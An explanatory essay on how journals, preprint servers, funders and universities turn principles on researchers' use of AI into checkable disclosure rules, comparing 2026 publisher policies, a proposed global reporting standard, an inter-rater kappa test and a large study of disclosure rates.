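# Turning AI Use Principles into Checkable Rules in Research: Disclosure, Checklists, Records and Penalties

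## From general principles to rules that can be checked

Researchers use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text from a written request, to draft papers, write code, search the literature and analyse data. Since 2023, journals, funders, universities and other research bodies have issued guidance on how researchers may use them. Much of the early guidance consisted of principles, which are general aims such as "be transparent", and did not make clear what would breach them. Editors and integrity officers therefore had little basis for deciding whether an author had complied. Many bodies have since written procedures instead, with forms, checklists, records and penalties.

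### Who can set the rules

Authority over how researchers use AI is split among several bodies. Each controls something researchers need, and its power over AI use extends about as far as that control.

A journal editor can reject a manuscript, ask for changes, publish a correction or retract a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises editors and publishers, has revised its retraction guidelines. The trade news service Knowledgespeak reported in *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* that they count undisclosed AI use among the kinds of misrepresentation that call for retraction. But a journal cannot search a laboratory's files or compel an author to hand over a chat history, so it can only ask questions and reject the paper if the answers are poor. Academic conferences, which publish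 much of the work in computer science, have similar powers and often use desk rejection, meaning rejection before full peer review.

Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, control who can post. In May 2026 arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computing, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked an LLM's output. After the ban, those authors can post a paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

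Because funders control money, they can set conditions for both applicants and reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large funder of biomedical research, does both. NIH (2026) accepts at most six applications a year that name the same principal investigator, refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, and bars its peer reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. When it suspects misconduct, it works with the government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI).

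Universities have the most power to enforce rules, because they employ the researcher and can usually obtain the records. In the United States they may also hold staff to standards of conduct that differ from the federal definition of research misconduct (roughly, fabrication, falsification or plagiarism). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional standards of conduct* (2024), a federal finding, or the lack of one, does not affect what a university decides under its own standards. A university can therefore discipline a scientist for concealing AI use even if the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) finds no misconduct, provided the university had a rule on the matter. ORI does not require universities to write policies on generative AI, but says such policies may help a committee decide a case. ORI itself makes few findings. It had made two in 2025 with two weeks of the year left,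 compared with an average of about ten a year, according to Retraction Watch's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). Editors, conference organisers and universities do most of the daily enforcement.

### What editors agreed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some journals soon published articles that listed a chatbot as an author. Editors' organisations responded quickly and in nearly the same terms. On 13 February 2023, COPE (2023) stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work and, as they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) gave similar reasons in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, noting that most jurisdictions require an author to be a legal person and that a chatbot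 cannot give final approval to a paper or answer for all of it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added guidance on AI in May 2023, as the European Medical Writers Association recorded in its *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)*.

These bodies can advise but not punish, and their guidance takes effect when a journal adopts it. They agreed that AI is never an author, that people are responsible for everything in a paper, including what a tool wrote, and that authors should declare their use of AI. ICMJE (2026) kept all three points when it gave AI its own section in January 2026. In July 2026, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a consultation paper for a planned international standard, again found strong agreement on authorship and human responsibility.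 They wrote that it was still unsettled how authors should show that responsibility.

### Why "be transparent" and "remain accountable" cannot be checked

The ban on AI authorship is easy to enforce, since any editor can read the list of authors and see whether ChatGPT is on it. The duty to be transparent is harder to enforce, because an editor can't tell from a manuscript why it doesn't mention AI. As Weaver and colleagues point out, the authors may have used none, used it in ways they thought too minor to report, used it heavily and chosen not to say so, or never considered the question.

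Non-disclosure is also common. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which a majority of researchers used AI in their work and around a third said they had never disclosed it when publishing. Some of that third may have had nothing that any policy required them to report, which makes their non-disclosure hard to judge. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use, but warns that authors may not disclose it even when asked.

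Honest authors will also disagree about which uses of AI transparency requires them to disclose, such as a grammar check or an afternoon of trying out ideas on a chatbot. Weaver and colleagues note that a philosopher may regard AI language editing as a substantive contribution, while people in other fields regard it as routine.

"Remain accountable" has a different defect. It doesn't require any specific act that an editor could check. Authors accept responsibility for a paper when they submit it, and they stay responsible whatever they do next. Until somebody finds a mistake, an author who read every AI-written sentence and an author who read none are equally accountable. The consultation paper includes sample statements that illustrate the problem. One is generic: "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content." Another reports that Author A re-ran all the analyses with established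 scripts and validated the results against the raw data. A sceptic could check the second statement, because it names a person and work that somebody else could repeat.

### The six parts of a checkable rule

To apply a rule to a real case, a checker has to know who must follow it, when it applies, what action it requires, what evidence that action leaves, who checks the evidence, and what happens if someone breaks the rule.

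Most official texts supply some of the six elements. COPE's 2023 statement binds authors. The trigger is using AI to write, make images, or collect or analyse data, and the required act is to report in the methods section which tool they used and how. That report is evidence of a sort, but COPE gave nobody the job of checking it and wrote only that authors are liable for breaches of publication ethics as a consequence. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* goes further. It says journals should require disclosure at submission and authors should describe their use in the cover letter and in the paper. It also says nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", but editors still have to work out which circumstances.

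Take the bare instruction "use AI transparently", and suppose a journal wants to make it checkable.

A checkable rule must first specify who has to follow it. A general instruction on AI use is addressed to nobody in particular, and on a paper with twelve authors, one may have used a chatbot without telling the rest. The journal can make the corresponding author responsible and require that author to ask the others before submitting.

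The trigger, which defines the uses of AI a rule covers, is the hardest part to write. "Any use of AI" would include spell-checkers, and "significant use" would leave the decision to the author. A list of acts works better: drafting or rewriting text, making a figure, writing code, and producing or analysing data. The list will still be wrong in some cases. For example, it covers a trivial chart but not a hypothesis suggested by a chatbot.

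The journal provides a field on the submission form for disclosing AI use. Authors enter the tool, the task, the part of the paper affected and the name of whoever checked the output. Authors with nothing to report must say so, which is called a null disclosure. An empty field then always means that the authors have not complied, and an author who conceals AI use has to make a false statement instead of just saying nothing.

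The field is evidence that the authors made a declaration. It is weak evidence that the declaration is true, so the journal also requires them to keep their prompts and the tool's output. Checking divides in the same way. An editorial assistant can see whether the field is complete. An editor looks at the records when a reviewer raises a specific doubt, and for a small random sample of papers. Last, the journal fixes the consequences in advance. The finished rule might run:

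> Before submission, the corresponding author must ask every co-author about AI use and complete the AI field. If any author used a generative AI tool to draft or rewrite text, make a figure, write code, or produce or analyse data, the field must list the tool and version, the task, the affected part of the paper, and the author who checked the output. If none did, the field must read "No reportable AI use". Correcting spelling and grammar is not reportable. Authors must keep prompts and outputs for three years after publication and supply them within 14 days of an editor's request. The journal returns submissions with an incomplete field. If the records are missing or contradict the field, the editor rejects the paper or, after publication, issues a correction. The editor reports deliberate false statements to the author's employer.

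Any two assistants would agree on whether the field is complete, but checking whether it is truthful remains difficult. Although the rule makes lying riskier, an author who falsely writes "No reportable AI use" and deletes the chat history leaves little evidence.

Weaver and colleagues list objections to compulsory null disclosures, in which authors must state that they did not use AI: they burden authors, reviewers and publishers, they single out AI in a way that may stigmatise it, and they could lock in a practice that soon looks obsolete. Many respondents to the first round of their consultation wanted a standard that prompts researchers to reflect, not one that polices them or becomes a box to tick. This concern has some merit. Studies have found that readers trust work less when its authors disclose AI use, so authors who disclose are already at a disadvantage, and penalties for honest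 mistakes in the form would add to it. But the concern is about checking and punishment, and it doesn't justify leaving authors unsure who must report what.

### Rules and standards

In legal terms, whoever writes the trigger has to choose between a bright-line rule, which depends on a plain fact such as a count, and a standard, which needs judgment in each case. For example, "do not exceed 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

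In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of costs. In his account, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when deciding a case. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what is allowed and for adjudicators judging what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

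A body drafts a policy once but judges every case, so whether a rule takes less time overall than a standard depends on the number of cases. If a rule takes *F* more hours to write and saves *c* hours per case, it saves time overall once there are more than *F*/*c* cases. For example, a rule that takes 200 extra hours to write and saves two hours per case breaks even at 100 cases. A small journal might take years to reach that number, while arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026 alone.

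The two kinds of command also fail in different ways, and NIH uses one of each. Its cap of six applications, adopted partly because AI was swelling their number, is easy to check. But it also blocks a seventh application from a scientist who wrote all seven without AI, which lawyers call overinclusion, and allows six from a scientist who had a chatbot write them all, which they call underinclusion. The ban on applications "substantially developed by AI" is aimed much more directly at what NIH objects to. However, two officials can read the same application and disagree, and an applicant who let a chatbot reorganise a section cannot be sure beforehand whether the ban applies.

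Weaver and colleagues propose that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or its reporting. They decided against a numerical threshold because nobody has a clear way to calculate what proportion of a result AI influenced. To clarify "substantive", they ask whether a peer in the discipline would reasonably need to know about the AI use to understand how the research was done or to assess its reliability. This test should help an honest author who is in doubt, but it will help an editor less in a dispute because peers differ on what they need to know.

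Kaplow also separated when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed it is, and drafters easily confuse the two. Simple rules and detailed standards are both possible. The consultation paper sorts research work into 18 categories, from idea generation to editing, but whether an author must disclose AI use in any of them still depends on how "substantive" is interpreted.

Some texts mix standards with bright-line rules. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described its threshold for suspension to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". That is a standard, but arXiv attached examples that work almost as bright lines: hallucinated references (AI-generated citations to works that do not exist) and a chatbot's own remarks left in the text. A moderator who finds either one needs little further judgement. The policy also covers "misleading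 content", which takes much more judgement to identify.

### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable when people can observe breaches, different people judge the same case alike, false accusations are rare, and breaches have consequences. Good drafting helps with each of these conditions but does not guarantee any of them.

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged as a breach. Even a good check can produce many of them when most authors are honest. If 50 of 1,000 papers break a rule, a check that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 950 will also accuse 19 innocent papers, so about three accusations in ten are wrong. A journal can accept that if the penalty is a polite query from the editor, but probably not if it is a year's ban.

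A penalty has to be applied often enough to matter, and that takes staff time. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that she welcomed arXiv's ban because the field has many rules and few ways to enforce them. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could keep it up. Thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references may reach the server each year, and staff would have to decide each case and then answer the appeals. Richardson said arXiv could save work by punishing only some cases, but authors would then have little reason to start checking their references.

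## Which uses of AI a rule covers

An editor who suspects that an author broke a disclosure rule must first decide whether the rule covered what the author did. That depends on the disclosure threshold, which separates the AI uses authors must report from those they may leave out. Several publishers changed their thresholds in 2026, partly because authors could not follow the old ones. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) announced new guidelines after a survey in which 74 per cent of researchers were unclear about what to disclose.

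### Ways to draw the line

The broadest rules cover every use of AI. In *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, Reiter and Berinsky set out the April 2026 rules of the American Journal of Political Science (AJPS), which they edit. Authors must disclose any AI tool they used to do the research or prepare the manuscript, and the editors' examples include proofreading and formatting. Authors don't have to judge whether a use matters, but they do have to know what counts as an AI tool, which is harder now that word processors, search engines and code editors have AI built in. A researcher who accepts one suggested line in a code editor has probably used an AI tool, but few would think to report it.

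Other publishers exempt particular tasks. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* does not require authors to declare copyediting by an LLM, even if it makes their text more concise. John Benjamins' *AI policy* lets authors use AI to correct spelling and grammar, and to format references, without disclosure. A list like this is almost clear-cut as long as the tasks are clearly defined. Language tasks often aren't, because a chatbot can fix a comma and restructure the sentence in response to a single request.

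A threshold can also depend on degree, using a word such as "significant" or "substantive". This covers unforeseen uses better than a list does. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) measure degree by how far a tool automates a scholarly task. For example, having a chatbot translate a whole article automates translation much more than using one to touch up the author's own translation. Rochester leaves disclosure decisions to disciplinary norms and the principal investigator's judgement, so two of its laboratories may report the same work differently.

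Whichever method editors choose, they have to decide whether they would rather restrict AI use too much or too little. BJPS (2026), the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, adopted its AI policy in October on the assumption that too much restriction is less risky than too little. It expects to change the policy as AI changes and philosophers reach a more settled view. But if a strict disclosure rule makes authors report every spelling check, readers may miss the disclosure that a model chose the statistical test.

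### What seven policies ask of authors

ICMJE's January 2026 section on AI requires authors to disclose their use of "AI-assisted technologies", with no exemptions. However, its advice to editors describes AI spelling and grammar checks as "generally viewed as acceptable", just after a sentence telling authors to disclose if and how they used AI. "Acceptable" here means that the checks are permitted, but a hurried author could easily take it to mean that they need not be disclosed.

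The American Physical Society (APS), which publishes *Physical Review Letters*, widened the uses of AI it permits in June 2026. It had allowed only polishing, condensing and light editing. Authors may now also use AI for literature synthesis, data analysis, scientific reasoning, figures and translation, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. The same news item says authors must disclose any use of AI, giving the tool's name and version, the help it gave, their prompts and how they verified the result. But *Physical Review Letters AI policy*, a guide from the manuscript-checking company Manusights, says APS exempts AI that polishes, condenses or lightly edits text. The exemption is probably real, because a short news item could easily leave it out and the guide also describes a permission for AI-assisted data graphics that fits only the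 new rules. An author who read only the news item would still report a light edit that the guide says is exempt.

The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, relies mostly on a list of uses. Its August 2026 update includes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, according to *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers. Two summaries, RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) and Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), agree on most of the details. Authors report AI used in the research in the Methods section, AI-made graphs of results in the figure legend, and help with writing, translation or literature searches in the acknowledgments.

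Elsevier, the largest commercial publisher covered here, combines a list of uses with the qualifier "substantive". Zhang (2026), writing for Elsevier in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that authors need not declare basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks but must declare "substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content". The declaration is a separate statement, and under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* it appears in the published article. Authors who used AI in the research itself describe that use in the Methods section, in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

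Oxford University Press announced in September 2026 that it expects authors to be transparent about "any significant use" of AI. Under its rule earlier in the year, according to Enago's *Oxford University Press AI Guidelines* (2026), authors could use AI to check grammar, spelling and syntax without a declaration, but for other uses of generative AI they had to describe the tool, its version, why they used it and how they validated the output. The new wording is less specific about which uses to disclose, unless the guidelines supply examples.

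PLOS, a non-profit publisher, also rewrote its policy in 2026. *Research integrity and publication ethics* describes a single PLOS policy for authors, editors and reviewers, with a new set of frequently asked questions and clearer disclosure requirements. *PLOS Medicine* still published an editorial on 2 December, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge and the PLOS Medicine Staff Editors, 2026), to give its authors further explanation. According to Manusights' *PLOS ONE AI policy*, authors must report content that AI generated or revised, but spelling, grammar and rephrasing are exempt. Authors will have trouble deciding whether AI "rephrased" their text or "revised" it.

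| Policy | Authors need not report | Authors must report |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | No exemption stated | Any AI-assisted technology used to produce the work |
| AJPS, April 2026 | No exemption stated | Any AI tool, with its provider and version, the task, and who reviewed the output |
| APS, June 2026 | Polishing, condensing and light editing, in Manusights' account; nothing, in Knowledgespeak's | Other uses, with the instructions given and the checks made |
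| JAMA Network, August 2026 | Grammar and spelling checks | Writing help, translation, literature searches, analysis code, research uses, data graphics |
| Elsevier, August 2026 | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks | Substantive changes to text, AI-made images, research uses |
| Oxford University Press, September 2026 | Grammar, spelling and syntax checks, under the rule before the update | "Any significant use" |
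| PLOS, 2026 | Spelling, grammar and rephrasing, in Manusights' account | Content that AI generated or revised |

Several of these bodies also forbid some uses of AI even when authors disclose them. The JAMA Network has the longest list. Its authors may not use AI to generate or format references, to draft opinion pieces, letters or online comments, or to write their replies to reviewers. They also may not submit clinical images that AI made or altered, unless the AI is part of the research method. RheumNow says the first two bans came about because editors had been receiving plausible citations to papers that don't exist and opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic. Editage notes that JAMA had previously discouraged some of these uses or been unclear about whether they were allowed.

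Elsevier's strictest bans cover images that serve as evidence. Authors may not use AI to create or alter microscopy, X-rays or other primary research images, though they may use it for a flow chart or a timeline. APS's documents contradict each other on AI images, according to Manusights. Its style guide bars images that generative AI made or modified, but its AI policy allows AI data visualisations that authors have verified and explained in the caption.

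Reiter and Berinsky use softer language at AJPS, where authors "should avoid" having AI draft the manuscript or substantial elements of it, such as the literature review, the theory or the interpretation of results. Yet their examples of uses to disclose include "drafting or revising individual passages". An author who has AI draft three paragraphs of a four-paragraph literature review cannot tell whether this is a use to avoid or one to disclose, and an editor who objects can cite only the words "should avoid".

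Journals and publishers can have different rules for even a routine task. If an author asks a chatbot to put 40 references into a journal's house style, John Benjamins does not require the author to mention it, AJPS requires the author to report it, and JAMA Network journals ban it.

### The proposed global threshold

A researcher who sends a rejected paper to a second journal may therefore have to rewrite the disclosure. In September 2025, the publishers' trade association STM released *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*, which sorts the ways AI can assist in preparing a manuscript so that publishers can write their rules in the same terms. According to a summary published by Library Learning Space, STM's reasons were that guidelines had fallen behind the tools and that authors did not know what to declare, reviewers did not know what was acceptable,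 and readers could not tell AI-generated content from human work.

STM, COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy are now backing a more ambitious reporting standard for AI in every kind of research article. Its organisers intend it to cover all AI tools, not only LLMs, and all tasks that might influence results, interpretation or reporting. It leaves out grant proposals, datasets and peer review reports for now, because agreeing on a standard for articles is already hard. The first round of consultation, from December 2025 to February 2026, was mostly about format. The International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) gave participants four pages on existing approaches and asked what structure would suit authors best. The threshold for disclosure came up in the second round, which began on 9 July 2026, according to STM's *AI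 disclosure in research* (2026).

Weaver and colleagues wrote the text for that round. It uses the threshold described in the previous section, under which authors report AI use with a "substantive" influence and decide what is substantive by asking what a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know.

Whether authors must disclose a use of AI is supposed to depend partly on whether AI shaped or made a decision that expert researchers would normally make. Checking the output later does not remove this duty. If a model screens 2,000 abstracts for a literature review and a researcher then confirms its choices, the authors still report the model. Without this rule, many authors would regard output they had checked as their own work. Disclosure is also supposed to depend on how far AI affected meaning, interpretation or results, whether in the research process or in the paper's text,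 figures and code.

Finally, repeated small uses may need disclosure even if each seems minor, because their effects can add up. Over a month, an author might accept sixty suggestions in a discussion section, each changing a word or two, and end up with a more confident argument than the one first written. This worry is sensible but hard to put in a rule. Nobody has said how many small uses are enough to require disclosure, an editor sees only the finished text, and the author may not have counted the suggestions or even remember them.

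A numerical threshold would remove that uncertainty, but Weaver and colleagues saw no clear way to calculate one. Counting words would not solve the problem, because a chatbot could write a third of a paper by tidying the methods section without changing the substance, or write one line of code that determines which patients enter the analysis.

The draft exempts technical or minor uses that do not affect meaning, such as spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting. Authors may report more than the draft requires, and it advises them to disclose when in doubt. That advice will prompt cautious authors to disclose but will have little effect on those who are confident that their use is exempt.

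For uses above the threshold, the authors propose 18 categories of research task:

- **Ideas and reading:** idea generation; hypothesis development; literature search; literature summarisation.
- **Design:** study or experiment design; data collection methodology; data analysis plan.
- **Data and analysis:** data collection; data creation; generating, refining or auditing computer code; cleaning, preprocessing or auditing data; quantitative analysis; qualitative analysis.
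- **Presentation:** data visualisation; figure or image generation; drafting the manuscript or abstract; translation; editing or rewriting, including reference lists.

The four headings are added here for convenience; the consultation text has a single list. Weaver and colleagues left out project management and fundraising because they considered AI use there unlikely to affect what an article reports. They promise to define each category in the final standard. The definitions will matter because asking an AI tool to shorten a paragraph summarising earlier studies could count as literature summarisation, drafting or editing.

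The second round ran until October 2026, and the organisers appear to have published no results by early December. Weaver and colleagues scheduled a third round for late 2026 and early 2027 to refine a draft they call the "Vancouver Standard", after the city where they discussed thresholds with integrity specialists in May. SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for the final version, which journals would then still have to adopt.

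### Three borderline uses

The policies of AJPS, Elsevier and the JAMA Network give different answers to some ordinary cases.

A chemist writing a discussion section in her second language might ask a chatbot to make it clearer and more concise, then keep most of the new version after reading it. At AJPS she would have to disclose this, since the editors list copyediting among the uses to report. She would also disclose it at a JAMA Network journal, because Editage lists rewriting paragraphs for clarity as a disclosable use and exempts only standard checks of grammar, syntax and spelling. At Elsevier, disclosure depends on whether the chatbot made "substantive changes to sentence structure", and two careful editors comparing her drafts could disagree about that. Polar Research would not require her to disclose it.

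The consultation draft exempts polishing that does not affect meaning, so the chemist has to notice any change in meaning herself. If the chatbot changed "may reduce" to "reduces", her claim would become stronger, and she could miss the change because the new sentence reads so well.

The rules cover analysis code much more clearly. Suppose an economist has an AI system write a script that merges two datasets and runs a regression. All three policies require him to report it. AJPS names code generation as a reportable use, and Elsevier asks authors to describe AI used in data analysis in the Methods section. According to Editage's summary of the JAMA rules, authors must state exactly what code the AI generated. The policies differ mainly in the detail they require. AJPS asks for the model's version and for who reviewed its output, while Elsevier asks for a reproducible description. The consultation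 draft would also require him to report the script if it made decisions that a researcher would normally make, such as dropping every row with a missing value.

The hardest of these cases leaves no trace in the paper. A biologist with an odd result asks a chatbot what might explain it, picks one of its five suggestions, designs an experiment to test it, and writes the article without further help. AJPS requires him to disclose this, because its rule covers the research behind the manuscript and lists research design as a common use. Elsevier lists idea generation among the ways AI can support manuscript preparation, which suggests that he should report it in the declaration. But Elsevier also requires AI use in research design to be reported in the Methods section, and the policy doesn't make clear which of the two he should use. Neither summary of the JAMA rules has an entry for a suggested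 hypothesis. He could treat it as a literature search, as part of the study's methods, or as a use the list doesn't cover.

Some journals go beyond disclosure and ban certain uses of AI. Yue Huairang (2026), in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范*, a Chinese news report on journals' new AI rules, describes a vocational education journal that bars authors from having generative AI pose research questions or build a theoretical framework for them. An author might still argue that he, not the chatbot, chose the question. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, criticizes journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI systems now help decide what to study. He proposes a short record kept during the work.

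### Testing a wording before adopting it

Disagreements like these are easy to find before a policy takes effect but hard to deal with afterwards, particularly for a publisher that applies one text in many offices. PLOS uses the same AI policy at *PLOS Biology*, which published 556 papers in 2025, and at *PLOS ONE*, which published 18,300, according to Manusights. At that volume, many people have to interpret the policy consistently.

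A journal can test this with a set of short case descriptions, such as the chemist's and the biologist's. Two editors get the draft rule and 100 cases, and each decides alone whether the author must disclose. Here is an invented result:

| | Editor B: disclose | Editor B: no need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor A: disclose** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Editor A: no need** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

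The editors agree on 70 cases, so observed agreement is 0.70. They would agree on some cases even if both guessed. Each editor answers "disclose" 55 per cent of the time, so by chance they would both say "disclose" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and both say "no need" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, removes the part that chance explains:

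κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These editors achieved about two fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance, so the 70 per cent figure makes them look more consistent than they were. Under such a rule, the outcome for many authors would depend on which editor handled the submission.

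The drafters can use the 30 disputed cases to see what to fix. If 20 of them involve language polishing, the journal can add a rule that settles those cases, such as requiring authors to report any tool that rewrote whole sentences. Suppose that in a second test both editors say "disclose" in 50 cases, both say "no need" in 40, and they disagree in 10, with each saying "disclose" in five of those. Observed agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is still 0.505, and kappa rises to about 0.80. The second test needs new cases because the editors will remember the old ones.

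Kappa also depends on which cases go into the set. Suppose both editors said "disclose" for 90 of 100 obvious cases and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "disclose" for five of them. They would again agree 90 per cent of the time, but each would say "disclose" for 95 cases, so chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa would fall slightly below zero. The set therefore needs plenty of cases on both sides of the line and close to it. The test can't show whether a rule that covers any use at all is useful, because both editors would answer "disclose" every time and agree perfectly, while the rule might still collect a great deal of trivia.

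Weaver and colleagues may already have collected good case descriptions. They asked each respondent for three examples from their own field: a use that needs disclosure, one that does not, and one that leaves them in doubt. A kappa test requires respondents to classify a common set of cases, which this survey did not ask them to do, but the doubtful examples would make a good set. Authors should take the test too, because they apply the threshold before any editor sees the paper. If they read it differently from the editors, even editors who agree with each other will be judging people who thought they had complied.

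## Disclosure statements and how often authors make them

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals and found that most journals with a disclosure rule ask authors to disclose AI use in the article itself, usually in the Methods section, in the acknowledgements or just before the references. Only a few collect this information through the submission system or the cover letter.

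Where authors disclose AI use affects who reads the disclosure. Editors see the answers on a submission form, but readers may not. Readers can see a note in the Methods next to the analysis it concerns, though anyone who wants to know everything AI did must search the whole article. A separate statement at the end is easier to find and to compare across articles, but Weaver and colleagues warn that it may lose meaning away from the research it describes. The *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, has authors report AI use both on the submission form and in a compulsory section of the paper. The section does not count towards the page limit.

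Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, reviewed 11 publishers' policies and found that they commonly ask authors to state the tool and its version, the part of the work it affected and what it did. *The African Journal Partnership Program's Guidance on Use of AI* also asks for the dates of use and the prompts. A statement can still be very short. The editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) end their own policy, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), with one line reporting that Jackson used Google searches, "which provide AI overviews", on 2 October 2026. If authors must report searches like that, almost all of them have something to disclose.

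An editor can check whether a statement exists, whether it names a tool and whether it agrees with the Methods, but journals don't always insist on these basics. In 2024, 31.4 per cent of authors who disclosed AI use to BMJ Group's medical journals did not name the tool, according to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a news report. It is much harder to establish whether a statement is true. A machine-learning lecturer told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that disclosure depends on the authors' willingness because "there is no proof in any sense".

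### Requiring authors to write "none"

When an article has no disclosure statement, an editor can't tell whether its authors used AI. Weaver and colleagues expect that a missing statement could one day mean "no substantive use", once disclosure is normal and carries no stigma, but they say it doesn't yet. For now they are considering a compulsory null disclosure, in which authors would confirm that none of their AI use reached the reporting threshold.

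Requiring authors to state that they did not use AI would follow the model of the conflict-of-interest statement. Many journals print "The authors declare no conflict of interest" on papers whose authors have nothing to declare, so a reader can tell a negative answer from a missing one. Weaver and colleagues note that AI disclosures and conflict-of-interest statements are both meant to help readers judge how reliable a paper is. One argument against the requirement is that authors do not have to certify that they used no other kind of software.

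A declaration of no AI use is harder to check, and harder to make accurately, than a declaration of no financial conflicts. A drug company that pays a researcher has its own record of the payment, so a journalist can expose a hidden one years later. A chat history usually sits in the author's own account, where the author can delete it. Authors also know who pays them, but to declare no AI use above a threshold, they must judge dozens of small acts over many months. Such a declaration is therefore most useful when the threshold is clear. If the rule covers only "substantive" use, an editor who reads "none" learns only that the author thought every use was minor.

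Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that authors may fear harm whether or not they report using AI, because an editor might mark down a polished paper that discloses AI use or wonder why authors who wrote awkwardly did not use it.

Jackson and colleagues now require an explicit AI statement in every paper that JCI and its sister journal *JCI Insight* publish. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, a set of guidelines from a specialist journal, recommends that every manuscript state whether the authors used generative AI, and that journals add a compulsory checkbox at submission. This takes authors a few seconds, which seems worthwhile while papers without a statement remain hard to interpret.

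### He and Bu's count

He and Bu's study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, is the largest test of journal policies so far. It covers the 5,235,012 papers published from January 2021 to June 2025 in journals in the top quarter of their subjects by citation ranking. One LLM sorted the journals' policies into types, a second LLM checked the sorting, and people settled the disagreements. In January 2025, 3,556 journals required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI and 2 allowed AI without disclosure, so about 70 per cent had a policy. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

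The researchers then estimated how much AI text the papers contained. They used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the mixture of human-like and AI-like writing that best accounts for the words in a large batch of abstracts, and does not judge single papers. The AI share rose steeply from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It rose about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one, with no significant difference in monthly growth. This pattern held across broad fields, groups of countries and levels of open access, and three other detection methods gave similar trends.

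He and Bu searched a smaller set of full texts for disclosures. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1 per cent) disclosed AI help with writing in the Methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They divided the estimated AI share for that quarter by the disclosure rate and found about 40 papers with signs of AI use for every paper that disclosed it.

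That ratio compares two group rates, so it doesn't show that 39 authors broke a rule for every one who disclosed. Nobody knows how many of the 40 should have included a statement. Many policies exempt language polishing, and He and Bu's method cannot tell polishing from drafting. It can also mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI text. Some of the papers appeared in journals that had no disclosure rule.

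The parallel growth is also open to doubt. He and Bu recorded only whether a journal had a policy, so strict and lax policies count the same. They also had no adoption dates, so a journal that adopted its policy in December 2024 counted as having one throughout 2023. Papers take months to reach print, and the researchers say the policies' effects may not show yet. In any case, a rule that permits AI and requires authors to report it was unlikely to slow the spread of AI.

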